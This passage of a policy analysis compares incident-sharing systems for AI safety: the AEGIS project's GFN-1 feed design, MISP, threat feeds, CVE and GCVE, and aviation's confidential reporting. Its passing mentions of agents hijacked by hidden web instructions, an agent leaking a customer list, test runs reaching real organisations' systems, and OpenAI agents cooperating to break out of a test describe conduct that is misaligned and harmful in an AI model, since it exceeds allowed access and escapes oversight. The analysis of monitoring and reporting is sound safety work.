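Competition may be another difference. When INPO began, most nuclear companies were regulated utilities with their own territories, so they didn't gain customers when a neighbour had trouble. The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling, but warned that oil companies might resist showing proprietary information to competitors. AI developers compete even more directly than oil companies. But competition doesn't have to ruin such an institute once it exists. From the late 1990s, about half of American reactors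 passed to companies that sold power in competitive markets, and the economist Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that the reactors' safety had not deteriorated.

AI developers also have a weaker sense of shared fate, though it may be growing. A customer who loses confidence in OpenAI can move to Anthropic the same day. But federal investigators subpoenaed both companies after the incidents of 2026, and the EU asked both for information. If one developer's failure regularly leads to investigations of all of them, each will have more reason to care how the others behave.

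The Frontier Model Forum is closer than SAFE to the early INPO in size and membership. Six companies with similar technology could inspect one another's test environments, and their chief executives could discuss the results. A bank, a chip maker and a security company have less to compare, although SAFE could still spread warnings among them. The Forum could pass anonymised lessons to SAFE, and it already says it wants its sharing to be compatible with other channels.

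Commercial pressure could come sooner than peer inspection, which would require an agreement among the developers, or a regulator with the power to stop them, which would require a law. Visa and Capital One could buy AI only from developers that report to an exchange, and insurers could charge more to cover agents built on models from developers that don't. That would give OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a financial reason to take part, even without a safe harbour.

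## Governance feeds published by each operator

A company that stays out of an exchange such as SAFE can still warn others by publishing its own governance feed. GFN-1 is a detailed design for a network of such feeds. It is part of AEGIS, a project led by Ken Tannenbaum that is developing software that sits between an AI agent and its tools and checks each action before it happens. GFN-1 would let organisations that run this software send one another notices and warnings.

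GFN-1 is one project's specification, and there is no public sign that any group of companies uses it. The project's March roadmap (AEGIS, 2026) placed it in the first of five stages and scheduled the federation network for the last, between mid-2027 and late 2028. By April, the project's site index (AEGIS, 2026) listed 73 specification documents, including five on the federation, but there is much less evidence for its claims. The AEGIS Initiative's *RFC-0009* (2026), which is supposed to match each claim with outside support, had an empty register in March. Tannenbaum's *AEGIS* reports a laboratory test with seven agents in which the software blocked every exploit evaluated. That result supports the checks on agents' actions, but it is not evidence that rival companies would publish honest notices or act on them.

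### One notice, step by step

Suppose that the shop whose agent emailed its customer list to a stranger runs AEGIS, and so does a second shop. Under the AEGIS Initiative's *RFC-0004* (2026) and AEGIS's *Article VIII — Collective Defense*, a notice would travel as follows:

1. The first shop fills in the category and severity of the incident, when it detected the incident, which systems were affected and whether it has contained the problem. It can also link to technical traces, such as the address of the web page with the hidden instruction.
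2. Its software adds a timestamp and a sequence number, then signs the notice with a secret key. The key belongs to the shop's decentralized identifier (DID), a name whose owner proves control with cryptography. Anyone with the matching public key can detect a forged or altered notice.
3. The second shop's software checks the signature. It rejects the notice if the timestamp differs from its own clock by more than five minutes, or if it has already received the same notice. Without these checks, an attacker could record a genuine alarm and replay it months later.
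4. The software weighs the notice by how far it trusts the publisher. The score has five factors: the publisher's class of identity, its past accuracy, the quality of its signals, its audits and its reputation in the federation.
5. If the score is high and the publisher is verified and in one of two trust classes, L1 or L2, the software accepts the notice automatically. It holds a low-trust notice until a person has reviewed it. When the class and the score point to different treatment, the stricter one applies.

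The five-minute rule applies to the time the shop sent the notice, so the shop can still report a failure from last month. But a subscriber that has been offline is supposed to detect missing sequence numbers and request the notices it missed. These will usually be more than five minutes old, so the specification, read literally, requires the subscriber to reject them. The AEGIS Initiative lists a standard procedure for requesting missed notices as an open question.

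A bigger weakness for learning is that an incident notice has no required field for the cause or the fix. AEGIS puts those in a separate signal type, the circumvention report, which must describe the technique and recommend mitigations. An operator that published only incident notices would tell others that an agent had leaked data, but not what to change.

### The price of silence

A publisher's trust score falls while it publishes nothing. The formula is

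T × e^(−0.01t),

where T is the score before the silence and t is its length. If t is in days, as in an AEGIS formula with the same constant, a publisher that starts at 0.90 loses half its score in 69 days.

| Days of silence | Trust score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.67 |
| 41 | 0.60 |
| 69 | 0.45 |
| 180 | 0.15 |

A publisher's score decays because its security may have changed since it last published. But a small operator that has one serious failure a year may have nothing else to publish, so its score will be lowest just when it has something important to report. It could keep its score up by publishing routine policy updates, but these would add noise for everyone else.

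### Signals advise, and weigh little

No member of the federation can order another to do anything. This protects members from one another's mistakes and prevents someone who steals one company's key from halting agents at every other company.

AEGIS first checks an action against the operator's own policy. If the policy allows the action, the software scores its risk from 0 to 10, with advisory reports from the federation making up 10% of the score. The other weights are 30% for the agent's recent failures, 25% for its reputation, 20% for the sensitivity of the action and 15% for how unusual it is (AEGIS, 2026). Each relevant report from the past 24 hours adds 2 points to the federation component, which is capped at 10, provided that the report's publisher has a trust score of at least 0.6.

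In AEGIS's own example, an agent queries security records at three in the morning, and one other member has reported an incident involving that kind of query. The action scores 0.4 for the agent's recent failures, 2.0 for its reputation, 5.0 for sensitivity, 7.0 for the unusual hour and 2.0 for the report. Multiplied by their weights, these add up to

0.12 + 0.5 + 1 + 1.05 + 0.2 = 2.87.

Changing only the number of reports gives:

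| Reports in the past 24 hours | Risk score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.67 | Allow, with extra monitoring |
| 1 | 2.87 | Allow, with extra monitoring |
| 3 | 3.27 | Allow, with extra monitoring |
| 5 or more | 3.67 | Allow, with extra monitoring |

A person reviews the action only if its score exceeds 5, and the software blocks it only if the score exceeds 8. One report can raise a borderline score from 4.9 to 5.1 and trigger a review, but all reports together can add at most one point. Each report stops counting after 24 hours, although the second shop may need weeks to fix the flaw. The second shop's protection therefore depends mainly on someone there reading the notice and changing the shop's policy. GFN-1 leaves this step, the adoption stage of learning time, to each operator.

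### Why a good record cannot cancel a block

An earlier version of RFC-0004 combined evidence of danger and reputation in one trust score. In March 2026, Mattijs Moens, founder of the company Sovereign Shield, pointed out a flaw in this design. If a thief stole the key of a publisher that had sent accurate notices for two years, the publisher's good record could outweigh the evidence of theft, and subscribers would go on accepting the thief's notices.

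AEGIS now keeps revocation separate from reputation. If a member's security has failed, revocation stops its signals regardless of its reputation. The same principle applies to agents, so the part of the software that blocks threats cannot read an agent's reputation. The AEGIS Initiative insists on this technical separation because a written rule against overriding blocks would be too easy to get around. The change is sensible, but Moens had not reviewed the full specification.

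The risk-scoring rules still let a good reputation offset a warning that is less severe than a block. If the agent in the example had a trust score of 0.95 instead of 0.80, its risk score would fall by 0.25 × (2.0 − 0.5) = 0.375, almost twice what one incident report adds. A hidden instruction can hijack an agent with a good record as easily as any other, so that record is a poor reason to discount a report of such an attack.

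### Hidden centres

The AEGIS Initiative rejected both a central broker for notices and a single authority for certificates, but its drafts reintroduce several central roles. Its *RFC-0018* (2026) describes attestations, which are signed certificates that an operator complies with rules such as the EU's AI Act. An operator can declare its own compliance at the lowest tier, but for any higher tier it needs a sponsor from a high trust class and a federation node willing to check its records. An operator does not appear to need an attestation to publish notices, though its audits count towards its trust score.

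| Function | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Approving an organisation that sponsors others for the first time | The AEGIS Initiative's dispute body, by hand |
| Hearing appeals over attestations | The same body, which the project has yet to set up |
| Deciding what evidence each set of rules requires | The AEGIS Initiative, at first |
| Listing the federation's services for newcomers | The project's main website |

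Attestation fees are also meant to be the network's main source of income, so the project would set the standards for a product it depends on selling. *RFC-0016* (Tannenbaum, 2026) makes adopting the AEGIS constitution a condition of joining, and Tannenbaum waived the draft's comment period under "sole-maintainer authority". This is normal for a young project with one maintainer, but it would be a serious problem if competing AI developers relied on the network.

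The draft on attestations also makes an exception to the principle that signals are only advisory. For attestations under continuous monitoring, a high-severity signal from a single publisher in the L1 class or above can trigger automatic revocation. A competitor could therefore lose its certificate because of a publisher's false accusation before anyone had investigated.

### The relays underneath

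GFN-1 would run on the AT Protocol, the technology behind the social network Bluesky. AEGIS (2026) gives the protocol's decentralized identities and verifiable records as the reasons for this choice. Each publisher keeps its records on its own data server or a hosted one. A relay collects new records from all the servers into one stream, which other services read. The stream has a backfill window, described in atproto's *Event Stream*, that lets subscribers catch up on records they missed.

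Anyone may run a relay, but *How decentralized is Bluesky really?* (Lemmer-Webber, 2024) found that in practice everybody used the same one. Running a relay took about 1 terabyte of storage in July 2024 and 5 terabytes four months later. An email-like system sends each message only to its recipients, whereas Bluesky sends every message to a relay, and services that read the network must search them all to find replies for their users. If several small relays each held only some of the messages, users would miss replies, so the design favours one large relay. An early notice from Bluesky warned these services that they would miss content unless they switched to its central relay.

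Lemmer-Webber, who helped write the rival standard ActivityPub, credits Bluesky with letting posts survive the loss of the server that held them, which she says ActivityPub networks don't do in practice. She concludes that Bluesky offers a "credible exit" from a dominant company without being decentralized.

Bryan Newbold, an engineer at Bluesky, disputed Lemmer-Webber's first estimate of about $55,000 a year for a rented server with enough storage. He found storage alone for about $512 a month, but she replied that this left out the database. In 2025 Bluesky changed the protocol so that a relay no longer had to keep the whole archive, and Newbold described running one for the full network at $34 a month. That largely answers the objection about cost. Lower costs do not make people use other relays, however, and if almost everyone reads from one relay, the network still depends on whoever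 runs it.

Storage costs matter even less for incident notices. AEGIS aims for a million events a month, which at 2 kilobytes each would take up 2 gigabytes, little enough to fit on a laptop. The more serious risk is that a relay drops a notice, by accident or under pressure. Sequence numbers help because a subscriber that receives notices 41 and 43 can detect the gap and request 42. But if the relay drops the latest notice, no gap appears until the publisher sends another.

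### False reports, collusion and omission

Reports can together add at most one point to a local decision, which limits both the damage from false reports and the good from true ones. A publisher should lose trust once others discover that a report is false, but checking is difficult. If a company invents an incident on its own systems, only that company has the logs.

Colluding publishers can endorse one another, since RFC-0004 lists endorsement by existing members as one way for a newcomer to gain initial trust. In AEGIS's separate score for agents, for example, an unknown agent normally starts at 0.50, or at 0.65 if enough members vouch for it (AEGIS, 2026). Sponsors of attestations lose trust when an operator they vouched for misbehaves, which should make them careful unless they are part of the scheme. Collusion may not be necessary, because the risk formula, taken literally, counts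 reports rather than publishers, so five notices from one trusted company have the same effect as one notice from each of five.

The hardest case to detect is an operator that omits its own failures, because a notice that nobody wrote leaves no gap in the numbering. The decay formula rewards publishing anything, even a harmless policy update. Attestations offer some protection because the checker samples 1% of the operator's records, with a minimum of 10 and a maximum of 1,000.

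Anthropic's search of its own evaluations in July suggests how little such a sample would find. Six of 141,006 test runs had entered real organisations' systems. If each run were one record, a sample of 1,000 would have about a 4% chance of including any of the six:

1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)⁶ ≈ 0.04.

Even then, the checker would have to recognise what the records showed. A dishonest operator could also remove the six before supplying the records. Anthropic searched all its records, but a feed cannot make an operator do so. A publisher that has never reported a circumvention could be safe, inattentive or dishonest, and the AEGIS Initiative has not settled how members should treat one.

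### How MISP servers exchange warnings

Computer security has had working federated networks for more than a decade. Thousands of organisations use MISP, free software that began in the Belgian military in 2011. A computer emergency team in Luxembourg now leads its development. Companies, governments and groups of specialists run their own MISP servers and choose which others to connect to.

Suppose a bank finds a malicious program on its network. An analyst creates an "event" on the bank's server containing the program's digital fingerprint and the internet addresses it contacted, chooses how widely the event may be shared, and publishes it. The bank's server then pushes the event to linked servers, or those servers pull it when they next connect. Each event has a unique identifier, so a server that receives it by two routes keeps one copy and updates it when the bank makes a correction.

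Sharing permissions can narrow as an event passes between servers. If the bank marks an event for "connected communities", the next server changes the label to "this community only", which stops the event from spreading indefinitely. The bank can also name the organisations allowed to see the event, or ask another organisation to publish it so that the bank's name does not appear. A federated system uses these controls to address concerns about reputation, but they rely on every server in the chain following the rules.

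Other organisations can send the bank proposed corrections, record that they have seen the same program, or flag an entry as a false positive. Each keeps its own copy of what it receives, so existing warnings survive if the bank's server fails. MISP is therefore good evidence that independent organisations can run a federated network for years without a central database, though this doesn't establish whether the warnings they share are any good.

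### What threat feeds contain

Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019), in *Reading the Tea Leaves*, compared 47 feeds of suspicious internet addresses and 8 feeds of malicious files, some free and some commercial. They measured how much the feeds overlapped, how long each took to list an item after another feed had listed it, and how accurate and complete they were.

Most of the feeds overlapped little, even when described as tracking the same kind of threat. Delays varied widely, and larger feeds were not reliably faster. To test accuracy, the researchers looked for addresses that did not belong in the feeds, such as those of popular websites or those no network was using. Most feeds had few of these, but some had enough to cause trouble for a company that automatically blocked every listed address. To test coverage, the researchers compared the feeds with scanners recorded at a large set of unused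 internet addresses. All the relevant feeds together listed less than 2% of these scanners.

Even paid feeds can be incomplete. In *A Different Cup of TI?*, Bouwman and colleagues (2020) compared two leading commercial suppliers of threat intelligence. For the 22 groups of attackers that both suppliers tracked, their indicators overlapped by an average of only 2.5% to 4.0%.

Low overlap between feeds means that each additional feed gives a subscriber new information, but also that subscribers can rarely check one feed against another. GFN-1 would have the same difficulty, because one of its five factors is a publisher's past accuracy, and someone has to establish whether the publisher's earlier notices were true.

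The comparison with threat feeds has limits. A threat feed may list millions of addresses, which attackers can change in minutes, whereas a notice about an AI agent describes a rarer event in more detail, so AI operators would probably publish fewer and more useful notices. Unlike the compilers of threat feeds, who report on attackers, AI operators would mostly be reporting their own failures, which gives them a reason to leave things out.

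### A government hub that lost its main contributors

The US government built a central alternative, Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), which began in 2016 and is run by what is now CISA. Companies and agencies send it technical signs of attacks in a standard format, and it forwards them to the other participants within minutes. It removes the sender's name unless the sender agrees to be identified.

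CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing programme was fast but not a success. In 2020 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that many of its cyber threat indicators lacked the context recipients needed to act on them, partly because few participants contributed anything. *CISA Faces Challenges Sharing Cyber Threat Information as Required by the Cybersecurity Act of 2015* (2024) found that the number of indicators shared fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, and that participation was at its lowest since 2017. CISA attributed much of the fall in indicators to one important federal contributor that stopped sharing because of security concerns. The inspector general also criticised CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep participants.

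AIS depended on too few contributors, and decentralizing the connections would not have changed that. A federated network would have lost the same indicators if the contributor had stopped publishing. A network of AI feeds would suffer similar damage if one large developer supplied most of the notices and then left. A federated network would, however, have kept working if CISA had shut down.

### A network that depends on one law

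Feeds run by independent companies can also depend on the same law, which leaves them all exposed if it fails. In the United States, this law is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, and the developers' confidential channels rely on its antitrust exemption. The Act also protects companies from lawsuits for sharing technical signs of attacks or defences against them. It keeps what they send the government out of public records and limits regulators' use of it against them. To be protected from lawsuits when sharing with the federal government, companies generally have to use the official process that AIS serves.

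Congress has let the Act lapse twice since September 2025 and keeps renewing it for short periods. In mid-November 2026 it was close to expiring again.

Servers can keep running when the Act lapses, but lawyers at hundreds of companies may all respond to the news by giving the same advice. Companies with separate feeds, keys and staff could then stop publishing in the same week. Because the sharing is confidential, there is little public evidence of how much companies held back during the lapses. European MISP communities operate under other laws and could have continued as before.

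Even if made permanent, the Act would leave much AI safety information unprotected. It covers cybersecurity threats, so it would probably apply to a notice about hidden instructions that hijack an agent, but not to one about discriminatory hiring software. It also protects only the sharing of information, so the shop's customers could still sue over the leaked list.

Operators in a network could give themselves some protection by agreeing in a contract not to sue one another over notices sent in good faith. That protection would not lapse if Congress missed a renewal deadline, but the contract would not bind their customers or the antitrust authorities. Independent feeds also need a shared name for each flaw. For software flaws, they take these names from a single catalogue of vulnerability numbers.

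## CVE: a vulnerability catalogue that depended on one government contract

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which dates from 1999, gives each publicly known software flaw one number, such as CVE-2023-40224, so that the maker's warning, a researcher's article and a bank's scanning software all identify it the same way. Hundreds of organisations issue the numbers, but the shared list has one operator and one US government sponsor. On 15 April 2025, its users learned that the operator's contract would expire the next day.

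### Many issuers, one list

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in an email program and tells the company that makes it. If the company is a CVE Numbering Authority, it decides whether the report describes a real vulnerability and, if so, assigns a number and publishes a short record in the central list. If the company is not an authority, another authority with a wider remit can issue the number. MITRE, the nonprofit that operates the programme, issues the number when no other authority does.

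The programme opened this role to more organisations in 2016, according to CyberScoop. In May 2026 ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, counted 510 authorities, nearly all of them in 42 countries. By August there were more than 530, including software vendors, research groups and national cybersecurity agencies, according to Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026).

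Naming and funding are much more centralized. All the authorities use one numbering scheme and publish to one list, which is meant to have one record per flaw. MITRE runs the list under a contract with CISA, the programme's only federal sponsor.

Having many issuers has helped CVE cope with a surge in new flaws, partly because researchers now use AI to find them. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that CVE had added more than 67,000 records in 2026 by 18 September and was forecast to add 96,000 over the whole year. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the total had passed 100,000 by 18 November. Between those dates, issuers published about 540 records a day, roughly double the earlier rate of 260.

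### How the National Vulnerability Database fell behind

A company's scanning software often needs more than a CVE record to work out which machines have a flaw. NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) copies each new record within about an hour. In a step NIST calls enrichment, NVD analysts then add details such as a severity score and a machine-readable list of affected products.

NIST's contract for the analysts lapsed in February 2024, and enrichment almost stopped. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) found that NIST had anticipated the problem since July 2022. A larger company had bought its contractor, and only small businesses were eligible for the renewal. CISA also did not renew its support for 2024, after supplying nearly $3.8 million, about half of the database's funding,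 in the 2023 financial year. NIST signed a new contract in May 2024 but had no fully trained team until November.

The CVE authorities kept issuing numbers, so the backlog of unprocessed records grew from about 13,000 at the start of June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025. NIST had announced that it would clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. That would have required processing about 6,200 records a month, but NIST has never processed more than 5,000 in a month.

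NIST was also late in enriching some urgent entries. The inspector general's office examined 226 flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and considered one weekday a reasonable time for enriching them. NIST took longer for 34% of them. Federal civilian agencies had two weeks to fix such flaws, so each day of delay left them less time to act on the details.

CISA began its own enrichment programme in May 2024, which could have served as a backup. But NIST would not use CISA's work until it updated its system in March 2025, because the old system would have presented the work as NIST's. By the end of 2025 the two agencies had duplicated at least 21,000 pieces of work. They also used the same contractor, so trouble at that company could have stopped both programmes.

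On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to add details to every CVE record in its database (NIST, 2026). The database still lists every record, but analysts now add details only to priority cases, such as flaws that attackers are already exploiting. NIST moved the backlog from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". Users can email NIST to ask for details on a particular record, and NIST will consider the request when it has the staff.

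The policy makes the workload manageable, but it mostly reclassifies the backlog instead of clearing it. At the late-2026 rate, authorities publish about 16,000 records a month, more than three times the most NIST has ever processed in a month. Companies must get the missing details elsewhere or work them out themselves. The inspector general surveyed security professionals who had complained to Congress about the database in 2024. Of those who answered, 75% said they now relied on it less, although 80% agreed that it still provided unique data.

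### The contract that nearly lapsed

The crisis over CVE lasted about a day. Government Technology reported that a letter from MITRE to the programme's board appeared online on Tuesday 15 April 2025, warning that the contract would expire on Wednesday. CISA used an option in the contract to extend it on Tuesday night and announced the extension on Wednesday. The Record reported that the contract was worth $57.8 million and that the extension ran for 11 months, to 16 March 2026.

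The catalogue kept running. MITRE told IT Brew (2025) on the Wednesday that the site would stay up, and CISA later blamed a short delay on a broad internal review of contracts. According to CPO Magazine, if the money had run out, the old records would have remained available on GitHub, but nobody would have added new ones. Newly discovered flaws would therefore have had no agreed name.

The more than 500 independent issuers of CVE numbers would not have prevented this, because they all publish through the same list. The security company VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case the system faltered. With these, it could have kept numbering flaws for a while, but other companies would have needed a new place to find its records.

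The programme's funding now looks safer. *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (CSO Online, 2026) reports that CISA and MITRE have renegotiated the contract, and that unnamed sources believe the programme has moved from discretionary spending to a protected line in CISA's budget. According to minutes of the board's January 2026 meeting, there would be "no funding cliff in March". But the contract is secret even from the board, whose 24 members mostly advise while MITRE makes the final decisions. MITRE has refused one member's repeated requests to see it. Outsiders therefore cannot check how long the money will last, or on what terms CISA could withdraw it.

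Two members of Congress proposed writing the programme into law, with a 15-member board to set its policies. The proposal failed to reach a vote in the House in July 2026. Government Executive quotes a CISA official who welcomed legal recognition but feared that detailed rules would make the programme less adaptable. A law would make it harder for an agency to drop CVE quietly, but Congress would still have to fund the programme.

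### The CVE Foundation and the European database

On the day the contract was due to expire, a member of the CVE board announced the CVE Foundation, a nonprofit that would take over MITRE's work, according to The Stack. It planned to raise money from companies and several governments. CyberScoop's *GCVE launches as a decentralized system for tracking software vulnerabilities* reported that the foundation's treasurer, Pete Allor, expected it could be operating by the end of 2025. Once CVE's funding looked secure, the foundation began to reconsider its plans, and Allor suggested to CSO Online that it could work with the existing programme instead of fighting to replace it.

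CISA argued in September 2025 that the programme should stay publicly maintained and neutral between vendors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program*. More funders would make CVE less dependent on one government, but if many were software companies, those companies would be funding the list that records flaws in their own products.

ENISA runs the European Vulnerability Database, which opened in May 2025. An EU directive had called for such a database in 2022, so the crisis did not prompt its creation. It gives European users another source of details about flaws, but it relies on CVE numbers, so it would not have solved the naming problem.

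In November 2025 ENISA also became a "Root" within CVE, a body that supervises a group of numbering authorities, and it wants to rise to the same level as CISA and MITRE. This would spread supervision across more governments, though the central list would still depend on the American contract. According to CSO Online, discussions have reportedly begun about amending an EU cybersecurity law so that it refers to an ENISA-managed identifier instead of CVE. Europe would then have its own official name for each flaw if CVE failed, but companies would have to match two names while both systems ran.

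### How GCVE numbers flaws without a central issuer

The most decentralized response came from CIRCL, the Luxembourg team that leads development of MISP. It announced the Global CVE Allocation System (GCVE) on 16 April 2025. Each GCVE number starts with a prefix that identifies the organization assigning the rest of the number, a little like the country code in an international telephone number.

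VulDB's *Global CVE Allocation System* gives an example from VulDB's own vulnerability database, where entry 305076 becomes GCVE-100-305076 because VulDB has the prefix 100. No other authority may use that prefix, so VulDB can issue a number without asking anyone or risking a duplicate. Prefix 0 is reserved for existing CVE numbers, so CVE-2023-40224 becomes GCVE-0-2023-40224.

Each authority publishes its records on its own servers. CIRCL maintains a signed directory of the authorities and their addresses. A user's software checks the signature, selects the authorities the user trusts and collects their records. *GCVE* (Dulaunoy, 2026), the system's design paper, argues that the directory is easier to copy than a central vulnerability database because it is much smaller.

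If CIRCL closed, existing authorities could keep numbering and publishing vulnerabilities, and users could find them using their existing copies of the directory. Only new members and changes of address would pose a problem. This would be a much milder failure than the one CVE faced in 2025. But CIRCL has considerable influence because it handles applications, develops the main software and runs a public database that combines more than 25 sources.

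### Duplicates and conflicting records

The drawback of GCVE's independence is that several authorities can number the same flaw, and nobody rules on which of them is right. GCVE describes multiple records as an intentional feature. Authorities are supposed to label how their records relate to others, using terms such as "equal", "subset", "overlap" and "opposes". If one authority records that a flaw affects a product and another disputes it, users decide which to believe.

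A common reference reduces the number of labels needed, just as a hub reduces the number of links between operators. If five authorities each publish a record of the same flaw, relating every pair of records takes 10 labels, but relating each record to a single CVE number takes five. Software can fill in some missing labels, since two records that both equal a third must equal each other. But if record A overlaps B and B overlaps C, software can't infer that A overlaps C, because the two may have nothing in common. GCVE is therefore easiest to use while CVE still supplies a common reference, which weakens the case for GCVE as a replacement if CVE shuts down.

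R Street Institute's *Europe’s GCVE Raises Concerns Over Fragmentation in Vulnerability Databases* quotes Haiman Wong, a fellow there, as saying that security usually benefits more from coordinated sources. foo.be's *Acknowledging Reality in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) replies that critics also feared Git, a tool that lets each programmer keep a full copy of a project, would fragment software, and it did not. But a project that uses Git normally has maintainers who decide which version is official, and GCVE deliberately has nobody in that role.

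Evidence could settle part of this argument, but there is little so far. Dulaunoy's list of future work includes studies comparing how quickly, completely and accurately centralized and decentralized systems publish, as well as better guidance on duplicates and conflicts.

GCVE is growing from a small base. GCVE (2026) reported seven new authorities between June and August 2026. Six were outside organisations, including SUSE, a Linux company, and Exim, which makes email server software. The seventh was the project's own channel for corrections to CVE records. CVE gained about 20 authorities between May and August. Organisations can join GCVE without leaving CVE, and VulDB issues both kinds of number.

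If CVE closed, researchers probably could not rely on GCVE immediately. Existing CVE authorities are eligible to join, but each has to apply, and scanning tools may need changes to read the new numbers. The security executive William Wright is more optimistic in Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Welcome Global Cybersecurity Vulnerability Enumeration Launch*, where he argues that researchers could rely on GCVE straight away.

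### When a vendor numbers its own flaws

In CVE, a vendor that is also a numbering authority is the first to judge reports about its own products. This makes some sense because the vendor knows the code and can prepare a fix before attackers learn of the flaw. But it can also reject a valid report, delay the record or describe a serious flaw as minor.

A researcher can appeal if a vendor refuses to assign a number to a flaw in its product. If the dispute is valid, MITRE can assign the number itself under the rules for its role as last resort. Delay may be harder to challenge, because a vendor that is still investigating has not refused.

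There are no good figures on how often vendors abuse this position. MITRE says disputes over published records are more common than disputes over whether to issue a number. This suggests that few researchers formally challenge a refusal, but some may give up. Mascellino reports that CISA's 2026 plan for improving CVE lists conflicts of interest "identified and resolved" as a possible measure but sets no target. Publishing that count would at least provide some evidence.

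Biased severity scores would be hard to detect. NIST officials told the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General that those who submit flaws may score them too favourably, but gave no evidence. The office then had two of its own specialists independently score each of 69 flaws. They agreed completely on only eight (12%). When people with no stake in the result disagree this much, a vendor's low score is weak evidence of bias.

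NIST's new policy removes one of the checks, because NIST no longer routinely adds its own severity score when a participant in the programme has supplied one. About 80% of participants already supplied scores in August 2025. The inspector general's office recommended cutting this duplicate scoring, which it estimated would free about $800,000 over two years. With so many records waiting, dropping it was probably right for most flaws. NIST could still check a small random sample of vendors' scores to see whether particular companies consistently rate their own flaws lower than others do.

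GCVE handles the same conflict by letting others publish. A researcher who disagrees with a vendor can ask another authority for a number, and the project is drafting a way for outsiders to propose corrections without changing the original record. This would prevent a vendor from suppressing a report, but mistaken reports would also stay in circulation.

AI companies now issue CVE numbers too. OpenAI's policy (OpenAI, 2025) covers security flaws in its own products that outsiders report, but not those that its standard internal processes find. The CVE programme has also temporarily authorised OpenAI and Anthropic to number flaws that their models discover in certain other software, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

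The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires human validation and a check for duplicates. An AI company may not assign a CVE number to a flaw in a product whose vendor is itself a numbering authority. Other vendors have 72 hours to use an authority of their choice before the AI company can issue the number. These rules should reduce duplicates, but they leave many vendors in control of records about their own products. The pilot will initially run for six months.

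### What AI reports need from a shared list

*Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security policy, observes that the numbering of flaws survived while the work of describing them broke down. The two functions need different designs because a late severity score from one body can easily be replaced with another body's score, but a flaw's number is useful only if others use it too.

| Function | One shared list? | Reason |
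|---|---|---|
| Naming a flaw | Yes, or one common reference | Different names hide the fact that two operators have the same problem |
| Finding the publishers | Yes, but a small directory is enough | Readers can keep copies |
| Publishing reports | No | Each operator can use its own server |
| Rating severity and suggesting fixes | No | Several opinions can sit beside one name, and operators run different systems |
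| Recording where a flaw has caused harm | No | Each observer sees different events |

The table depends on people recognising when two reports describe the same flaw, which is harder for AI. A software flaw usually lies in particular code, and changing that code fixes it. If the same hidden instruction hijacks agents from five developers, that could count as one flaw in how agents read text or as five flaws in five products. Software companies faced similar questions about shared components, but AI developers often cannot identify the faulty part. They would need a rule for what counts as one flaw before a catalogue of AI flaws could follow CVE's principle of one record per flaw.

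Incidents need a shared list less than flaws do. Each happens at a particular time to particular organisations, so an operator could number its incidents under its own prefix, as in GCVE. But an incident involving two organisations could then get two numbers. Hugging Face and OpenAI would have numbered the July 2026 intrusion separately, and the numbers would not have helped them discover that they were investigating the same event. The AI Incident Database can group several accounts under one number, but only after somebody has published them.

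CVE also covers too little to serve as the whole catalogue for AI. A CVE number can identify the flaw in JFrog's software that OpenAI's agents exploited, but not the agents' decision to cooperate and break out of a test. An AI catalogue could add names for failures in a model's behaviour and use CVE numbers for ordinary software flaws, so that operators wouldn't have to match two sets of names for the same flaws.

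The operator of such a catalogue could avoid CVE's position in April 2025 at modest cost by publishing its contract, seeking more than one funder and giving each issuer a reserve of numbers. It would also need a second organisation ready to accept new records, because a public copy of the old ones would not provide a way to identify new flaws.

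## Aviation: confidential reports to a body that cannot punish

A catalogue can only include failures that somebody reports. American aviation has spent half a century persuading people to report their own mistakes. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) inspired SAFE.

The system grew out of the crash of TWA Flight 514 on 1 December 1974. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to Dulles Airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly escaped. They told United, which warned its other pilots. But according to NASA's *ASRS*, a paper on confidential reporting, United had no way to share the warning with other airlines.

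### Why the regulator could not collect the reports itself

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started its own reporting programme in spring 1975. It promised not to use reports against the people who sent them, and to waive discipline unless the event involved an accident, a crime or serious misconduct. Reynard, then director of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), recalls in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that people in aviation had misgivings anyway, because the FAA also enforced the rules.

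The FAA then asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to take over, and NASA began accepting reports on 15 April 1976. The FAA had already offered similar protections, so the main change was who read the reports. Billings recorded 1,464 reports in NASA's first quarter, but there is no matching figure for the FAA's programme to show how much the change of recipient affected reporting. AOPA, an association of private pilots, adds that legislation named NASA as the recipient, rather than any third party outside the FAA, and that this helped to build trust.

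### What happens to a report

Gabriel Accascina, the pilot who criticised the SAFE draft, once filed a report himself. He writes in CircleID that he clipped the corner of controlled airspace in California because another radio call had covered part of the controller's message. He thought the controller had cleared him to enter, but the instruction was to remain clear. Radar could have shown his route but not this misunderstanding.

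FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describe how NASA handles such a report:

1. The pilot fills in a form. A strip at the top holds the pilot's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. These reports keep their names.
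3. If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA removes the identifying details and alerts an organisation that can fix it.
4. Analysts choose some reports for closer study, and may telephone the pilot with questions.
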